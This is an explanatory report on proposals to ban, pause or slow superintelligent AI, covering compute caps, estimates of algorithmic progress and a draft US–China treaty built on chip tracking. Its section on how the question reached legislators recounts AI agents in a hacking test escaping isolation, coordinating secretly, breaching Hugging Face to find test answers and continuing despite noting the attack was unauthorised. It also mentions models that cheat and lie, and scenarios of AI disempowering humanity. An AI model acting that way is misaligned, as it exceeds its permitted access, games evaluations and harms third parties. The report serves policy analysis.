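# Policies to prevent or delay superintelligent AI, and the pressure on legislators to adopt them

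## What is superintelligence, and why do some people want it prevented or delayed?

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. A growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians want governments to stop them, permanently or until there is strong reason to think the result would be safe. Their proposals include treaties, national laws and caps on the computing power developers may use. In the United States, campaigners also press for such laws by grading members of Congress on their AI records.

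Advocates define superintelligence slightly differently, and the differences would matter in a statute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, requires only that it outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet the second definition well before the first. In Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, describes a mind smarter than any human and "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Read literally, his definition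 would exempt a superhuman system that its owners could still switch off.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before superintelligence, and they worry about it largely because it could take over AI research and bring superintelligence sooner.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is already close enough to AGI for people to argue about the label, though it does not yet surpass the best humans at nearly everything. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its Astra model in 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as AGI. Frontier systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, sometimes in large groups. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)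 describes models that, without sufficient safeguards, can find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems. The company expects many outside models to match them soon. In September, while announcing a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a significantly more powerful one on 28 August, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

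American government documents now use the word more broadly than the people who want superintelligence stopped, who mean the older, narrower thing. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which comes from the existing statute on AI and covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set, including a film recommender. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. California's governor, Gavin Newsom,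 has told state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to reserve the new one for systems that come close to meeting the narrower definition or go beyond it.

### How developers make a frontier system

Developers build a frontier system from a very large network of adjustable numbers called weights. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. An automated process called training feeds the network data and keeps changing the weights until its output improves, so developers do not write the system's behaviour line by line.

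Training on this scale takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both near the frontier in 2025. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a break would need about 127 years for the smaller of those runs, and a thousand such chips would need about 46 days.

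Besides chips, the algorithms (the methods for training and running the network) also improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable system each year. Skilled researchers and engineers make these improvements, and AI systems increasingly contribute alongside them.

### The argument for stopping

The argument begins with the stated goal of many leading AI companies, noted in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, to build superintelligence in the coming decade. Their own products may help them do it, because once AI systems can do AI research, each generation could speed up work on the next, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033, and they think substantially superhuman AI could follow within months or a few years.

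Another concern is control. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. Training sets the system's weights automatically, so nobody can write in a goal by hand or say with certainty how the system would act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues point to failures on much easier problems. Users can still get forbidden output from frontier models by wording their requests carefully, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. These failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that better methods won't arrive in time. Scher and colleagues admit that they offer intuitions about the difficulty of alignment, not a full defence.

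Engineers learn from accidents with most technologies, but losing control of a system that outclassed humans at every kind of thinking might leave nobody able to try again. The system could permanently disempower humanity, and people might die out because it acted to stop them building competitors or because it pursued goals that did not require human survival. On this view, the hardest alignment problems appear only when systems are capable enough for a mistake to be final, so success with weaker systems is less reassuring than it seems.

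Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the starkest version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so they are not independent judges of the book. But their case for a halt requires a much weaker claim than the book's. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and many others take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

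Figures like 10% are based on opinion, not measurement. Nolan reports that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. When asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical respondent said 10%. The narrower question drew the higher number, which suggests that neither figure is very reliable. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, a large minority of respondents (38%) gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

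Others reject the premises. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, say that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better and will help make their successors safe. Some critics regard talk of doom as another form of hype. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Still others accept that there is some risk but think waiting would do more harm.

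### Bans, pauses and slowdowns

People who accept all or part of the argument ask for quite different policies. A ban is a prohibition with no end date. Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence and, separately, an immediate pause on advanced AI development.

The signatories of FLI's statement of 22 October 2025 call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold: most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". They do not specify how either condition would be measured, including whose consensus counts and whether a poll, an election or a referendum would show buy-in. Such a prohibition could last indefinitely, or end as soon as a government decided that the conditions had been met.

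Even sympathetic readers disagree about what to call the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) uses the word "ban", and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* uses "moratorium". Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, says in a comment quoted by Hardin that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

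The unusually mixed list of signatories includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; five Nobel laureates; Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama; the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck; and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatories. Alongside the statement, FLI published a national US poll in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, used the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because people can decline to endorse the status quo without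 opposing the race.

A pause is a temporary halt that ends on a date or once stated conditions hold. The best-known proposal is an open letter that FLI published in March 2023, signed by Elon Musk among others, asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A pause that ends on conditions looks a lot like a conditional ban, but in practice the 2023 letter would have delayed the next round of frontier models, while the 2025 statement would forbid only one kind of system, which does not exist yet. Since superintelligence would presumably come out of the same sort of training runs as its predecessors, that distinction may be hard to maintain.

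A slowdown lets development continue at a lower speed. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They left open when the tools should be used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has gone a little further and favours both voluntary steps to slow the pace and binding rules on all the companies.

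### How the question reached legislators

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke in and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, and it did not know whose AI was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

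According to OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, the company was testing how well several models could hack, and had relaxed some safeguards to do so. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some got stuck, left messages for one another on an internal server, found a way online, and searched for the test answers on other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Many were working on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. At least one agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but the intrusion continued.

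The incident bears more on the argument's claim about control than on its claim about catastrophe. No human directed the attack, and the barriers OpenAI had built to prevent one failed. But the goal was narrow, the test called for hacking, and engineers at both companies contained the damage. However, although an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, the company's own alarm did not lead it to the intrusion until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it.

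On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces his post, which says the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put the risk above 10% within the next decade, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The posts are solid evidence that some insiders believe this but much weaker evidence that it is true, and Axios calls the warnings impossible to validate. Critics suspect the companies of talking up their products to raise their valuations. Coxon responds in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his equity vested, which addresses his own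 motives but not those of colleagues who stayed at a company preparing to sell shares.

Legislators responded to both events. State lawmakers behind three AI safety laws had already called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in a letter of 4 September, published on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), and urged the companies to coordinate the pace of development. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, and that Sanders arranged a closed briefing for colleagues. LaCasse seems to overstate the effect of Coxon's resignation in saying that it largely motivated a bipartisan safety bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. LaCasse's source, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains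 momentum on the Hill*, reports that the warning alarmed some lawmakers but that the bill was already in the works. Cruz described the bill's subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", and it was not intended to stop AI development. Sanders continued to support the ban and the pause, and in early December he declared AI a national emergency.

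## What would a policy have to control?

Sanders's ban, a treaty and a six-month pause would bind different parties for different lengths of time. But each has to stop somebody from building a certain kind of system, and that requirement determines much of what the policy must contain.

### The requirements

The rule has to take effect before anyone builds a superintelligence, because such a system would by definition outperform the people policing it. Regulators therefore need a trigger they can check in advance, probably set some way below superintelligence. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who co-wrote the draft international agreement with Scher and others, calls a system catastrophically dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm itself, substantially help to build a system that would, or be modified to do either. This definition is very broad, and some systems that already help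 with AI research might meet it.

A policy would have to intervene this early because a finished model is hard to contain. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. A developer who deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. If regulators miss the training run, they have to watch every small cluster that could run the model, which is far more intrusive than watching a few large data centres.

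The remaining requirements are easier to state than to meet:

- The policy has to cover every actor able to build the system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.
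- It has to control at least one input that developers cannot do without. Chips, algorithms, data and skilled people are the candidates. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several plans for a halt, and all of them need substantial control over compute.
- Inspectors or rival governments need a good chance of detecting a violation. The absolute number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the world's stock, since a small fraction of a very large stock may be enough for one forbidden run.
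- Somebody has to be able and willing to stop a violator, including one who makes no secret of it.
- The rule has to endure while chips get cheaper, methods improve and governments change.
- It needs an exit condition, and somebody with the authority to decide that developers have met it.

Even with a permanent ban, legislators would want some way to correct a badly drawn rule. With a conditional ban, the conditions for lifting it matter a great deal. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest is for alignment research to have a years-long record of solving its problems. That is more concrete than the "broad scientific consensus" in the Future of Life Institute's statement, though somebody would still have to judge which problems count as solved.

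### Why prevention demands more than delay

A policy can delay superintelligence even if its controls are incomplete. To give alignment researchers five more years, it only has to hold back the few developers who could otherwise build superintelligence in that time, and it may still succeed if it gradually becomes less effective. A policy of prevention has to stop everyone who might ever become capable of building it, by any method, for as long as the danger lasts.

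Small annual risks also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 2% chance of failing each year. It then has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 36% chance of lasting fifty. A regime that looks reliable enough for a pause would therefore be unlikely to last as a permanent ban.

This is partly why people with different end goals can support the same early steps. Barnett recommends tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated now, at fairly small cost, so that governments could still restrain development later. But someone who wants prevention has to worry much more about what cannot be reversed. Barnett judges that governments could correct a failure of chip monitoring but could hardly undo better algorithms or the release of a dangerous model.

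### Capability or compute as the trigger

People fear AI's capabilities, so a capability test would be the natural trigger for a policy. For example, a legislature could forbid any system that can automate AI research, and the rule would stay relevant however developers built the system.

Developers have to train a system before anyone can test it, and nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that evaluators do not yet know how to make tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. Changing the wording of a prompt can shift the results considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

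The review also cites the researcher Righetti's point that if a model fails a test of some dangerous capability, it is probably safe in that respect, but if it passes, it may still be harmless. For example, a model that answers questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. A government that waits for proof of danger will therefore often lack it. Other researchers want developers to supply evidence of safety instead. Weak evidence would then count against the developer, though it would be no stronger than before.

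A rule based on training compute is much easier to apply in advance. A developer has to plan the size of a large run before starting it, and the chips it needs come from very few factories. More compute also tends to produce a more capable system, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. But these laws only summarize past results, and they describe average performance better than they predict any particular dangerous skill.

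In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. A low cap on compute will forbid many harmless systems, while a high one may let a dangerous system through. Aguirre still favours caps but concedes that they are unlikely to stop a disruptive AGI unless they are quite low. Proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a million, which suggests that people know little about where the danger begins.

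Scholefield and colleagues consider what regulators could measure instead of compute. The design of a model and the quality of its data are hard to quantify, and the number of weights mostly tracks compute while being harder to monitor. Most proposals therefore use compute as a first filter and add capability tests for models above the threshold. This is sensible for regulation, but a policy meant to prevent superintelligence has to rely almost entirely on the compute filter, because the tests come after training.

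### How long a cap would last

A fixed cap weakens with algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same compute go further each year.

If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years the largest run allowed under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP achieves with today's methods. It will match what 10²⁷ FLOP achieves today when *g*ᵗ = 1,000, or *t* = log 1,000 ÷ log *g*.

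At an illustrative rate of a factor of 3 per year, the answer is about 6.3 years. It is about 17 years at a factor of 1.5, and 3 years at a factor of 10.

The target is only a little beyond current practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and says that compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, developers would cover the remaining factor of ten in less than a year and a half. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so this calculation shows how long the cap would last against one chosen level of compute, not when superintelligence would arrive.

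Regulators could lower the cap to keep up, and several proposals call for regular reviews. But to match threefold yearly gains, the limit would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP after ten years. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish such a run in under five hours. Long before the ten years were up, inspectors would be trying to police ordinary businesses and universities.

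Cheaper hardware adds to the problem by letting more people afford a run and making it easier to hide, though the run still takes the same number of operations. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from algorithmic progress, that would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 4.5 a year, and by a factor of 1,000 in about 4.6 years.

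### How fast methods are really improving

The figure of 3 times a year comes from a widely cited 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64. Newer work has not narrowed the range much.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviews the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and calls much of it shoddy. Its best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year. This includes improvements made after the main phase of training, which most studies largely miss. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares released models that reach the same benchmark scores with less and less compute. It finds an annual factor of 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the results,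 and gives an overall forecast of 20.

Controlled experiments give much lower numbers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using each year's published methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.57 a year. At their largest budget, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four earlier estimates and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year. That figure relies on *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures how quickly the compute needed to *run* a model has fallen, so it is not quite the quantity a training cap depends on.

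The last column below applies the same formula to these rates, and to one from an MIT-led team whose argument comes next.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year (range) | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments on small models | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 15 (14–17) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to larger scales | 2.1 | 9 |
| Tadepalli | Pooled estimates, mainly of running models | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 7.5 (3.4–16) |
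| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 (2–50) | 3 (1.8–10) |
| MIRI | Forecast for matching existing models | 20 (2–200) | 2.3 (1.3–10) |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Patel and Han give one standard deviation, while Epoch AI and MIRI give 80% intervals based largely on judgement. Patel and Han expect their figure to be too low, because many improvements help only larger models and they left out synthetic data. By contrast, critics commenting on the full version of the MIRI post objected that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) move some of the computation from training to use.

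Another reason to discount the highest figures is that MIRI measures how fast developers catch up, and a developer catching up can learn from a better model that already exists. If governments imposed the cap before anyone had trained a system with 10²⁷ FLOP, nobody could copy one. If they waited until such systems were common, the faster rate would apply. An early cap therefore looks considerably more durable than a late one, even at the same number of FLOP.

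### The case that compute limits bind more tightly

The worked example assumes that methods would keep improving as fast under a cap as they did before it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt this.

Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with individual innovations removed and took estimates for other innovations from the literature. Together, these innovations explained less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that help more in larger training runs: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.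 Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that, at the scale of 2023, the transformer made training about 352 times more efficient and the better balance made it 3.7 times more efficient. The remaining innovations together contributed a factor of 2.6.

On this account, much apparent progress in methods was a by-product of growing compute, so holding compute fixed would slow that progress too. It might also hinder discovery, because an idea that matters enormously in a large training run can look unimpressive in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. A naive extrapolation of the 2.6-fold gain over eleven years implies that a thousandfold improvement would take about 80 years.

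A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would not reliably prevent large algorithmic gains. It is about 77 times larger than the run for which these gains were calculated, so another invention as good as the transformer could deliver a huge improvement at once without breaking the rule. Progress under a cap might be slow for years and then jump, which is a problem for a regulator who reviews the threshold annually. The evidence is also rather thin. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, while the conclusions concern runs many thousands of times larger.

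Patel and Han's experiment held compute fixed, as a cap would, and efficiency still improved, mainly through better selection of data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a similar rate, around 1.6 times a year, even with the amount of data and model size held fixed. So a cap probably wouldn't stop algorithmic progress, but the rate under it could easily be lower than the 10 or 20 times a year that comparisons of released models suggest. By this yardstick, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with no limits on research might plausibly last from a few years to a couple of decades.

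### Other ways round a compute threshold

Distillation means training a smaller model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. A developer could use distillation to reproduce a frontier model with a training run below the cap. Regulators could count the teacher's compute as well, although a developer who had copied a rival's model might not admit it. Distillation mostly brings the student up towards the teacher's level, so it would help developers who are behind reach today's frontier but do much less to help anyone surpass it.

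Developers can also use more compute when they run a model, as they routinely do with reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute for the main phase of training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the current legal thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

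To close that gap, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined score, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute, though it calls the score imperfect. *Keep the Future Human* would add a speed limit, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, on the systems that produce a model's output. Barnett is somewhat less worried, because reaching dangerous capabilities through run-time compute might take so much of it that only large, already monitored clusters could do it. That argument holds only if the amount required stays large.

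Spreading training over many sites doesn't change the total number of operations, so a run above the cap would still be illegal. But inspectors looking for one enormous data centre could miss hundreds of small ones working together over the internet. Frontier companies and smaller groups continue to publish better techniques for distributed training. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. Barnett thinks competent adversaries might evade detection by internet providers, and lowering the monitoring threshold would bring many more computer owners under surveillance.

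### Restricting research, and AI systems that do research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute cap alone won't stay effective, and they would also restrict research. They start from steady threefold improvement each year, but they worry at least as much about sudden jumps, which would give regulators little warning. They also mention alternatives to today's deep learning that might need so little compute that a cap would be irrelevant. Barnett thinks any halt lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research.

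Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and want to confine the restrictions to work on more capable general-purpose systems and on methods that would defeat monitoring. They think this is feasible because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the relevant skills. Still, ideas are much harder to detect than data centres. Whether the restriction is justified depends heavily on the dispute about rates. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, capping compute already achieves much of what research limits would. If Epoch AI's best guess holds under a cap, a policy without research limits could be obsolete within about three years.

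AI systems that do AI research could shorten these times. Doubling the pace of research would raise a gain of 3 times a year to 9 times a year, and cut the 6.3 years in the example to about 3.1. With recursive self-improvement, the pace might keep rising.

Tadepalli asks whether such a loop could sustain itself with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. One condition is that when cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of AI systems must more than double, so that the gain can sustain the next round. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.1, which is barely enough, and the plausible range extends well above and below that. The other condition, that AI keeps taking over the remaining research tasks fast enough, looks easier to meet. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability.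 The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and for experiments. A cap would create at least a shortage of training compute, so the result probably overstates the danger under a well-enforced cap.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the self-improvement loop is not yet self-sustaining. In their model, it would become so if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the figure has been around 9%, though it seems to be rising. Other constraints may also slow the loop. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of virtual researchers would struggle to divide up their work and recombine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence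 explosion* (2026) finds data shortages that would slow the acceleration, but none severe enough to stop it.

AI systems that can do AI research would make regulation harder even before any intelligence explosion. They use compute when they run, so a cap on training would not restrict their work, and interviews with human scientists would reveal little about what the systems had found. Governments would have to monitor what people ran on their chips as well as what they trained. That is why Barnett, Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before anyone has automated AI research, when the case for halting would still rest largely on forecasts.

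## How would an international agreement to halt development work?

The most detailed proposal so far is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary and precedents, mostly from nuclear and chemical arms control. In a shorter conference version, published in July 2026, they present the agreement as one way to carry out the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's signatories had called for. They treat their numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

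Article I commits each member not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so in practice the draft relies mostly on agreed limits on computing. Anyone who trains a system beyond those limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

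### Who would run it

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Other states could join the agreement, and some might later join the Council. States outside the Council could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules quickly and that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI.

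A Coalition Technical Body under the Council coordinates inspections and keeps the technical definitions up to date. Its Director-General can change the training limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a parallel version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same training limits, but its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and decides most questions by majority vote. A majority could order an inspection in China or the United States over that country's objection. It could also outvote both countries together, which probably makes this version harder to sell to them, since they would be giving up the most.

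Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but many states don't recognise it, which makes it awkward to include in an agreement. It is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest the same approach for chips.

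### What training would remain legal

The draft sorts training runs by their total FLOP:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code, their data and an estimate of the compute before they start. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Developers may use only methods on an approved list, and the Technical Body can pause the run.
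- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training.
- For models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.

The last rule exists because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, and no government could recall every copy. The agreement would therefore let people keep using these models but not improve them much. The Technical Body could exempt models for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even if their training exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP.

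Treaties have set limits below current practice before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Computations are harder to count than warships, and most of the draft deals with that problem.

### Following the chips

Members would begin verifying one another's compliance at the chip factory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that etch the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory the chips need. Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's growing chip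 industry complicates this, but they still think it is feasible.

Next, governments would have to find the chips that people already own. They would require owners to report them, check the reports against several years of sales records, and interview the technicians who build and maintain data centres. Satellites could help find the biggest sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre. Smuggled chips won't appear in sales records, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

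The third step is to gather the chips in declared sites. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

Article V gives members 120 days to finish all this. Under the paper's timetable, inspectors would reach clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, but they would have two years to reach the rest. The 120-day deadline therefore looks unrealistic for small clusters, although most chips are in a few big facilities and would soon be monitored.

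Inspectors would then check what the declared chips are doing. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so slower network cables can let a data centre run models but not train them. Owners would also declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some to see whether the results match. Cameras and power meters would add evidence. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

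It is much harder to tell whether somebody is using a finished model for forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult such monitoring would be. They could largely set the problem aside because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption is now much less plausible.

The last step is to search for chips that nobody declared. The draft relies mainly on national intelligence agencies, and it offers whistleblowers and their families protection and asylum. A member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

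However, the Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil. This makes the draft's strongest tool for finding hidden chips least effective against the two countries most able to hide them. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification programmes, with full access to everything the Technical Body learns, and a veto would also look suspicious.

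### How many hidden chips would be enough?

The 16-chip threshold is meant to make illegal training on undeclared hardware impractically slow. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum speed in the common 16-bit number format, a thousand of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while sixteen would take about five years.

Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen chips would take only two years, because they assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which they process about twice as fast, and run at 50% of maximum speed. Each chip would then perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so dividing the times below by 2.5 gives their figures.

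| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in one year | Ease of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
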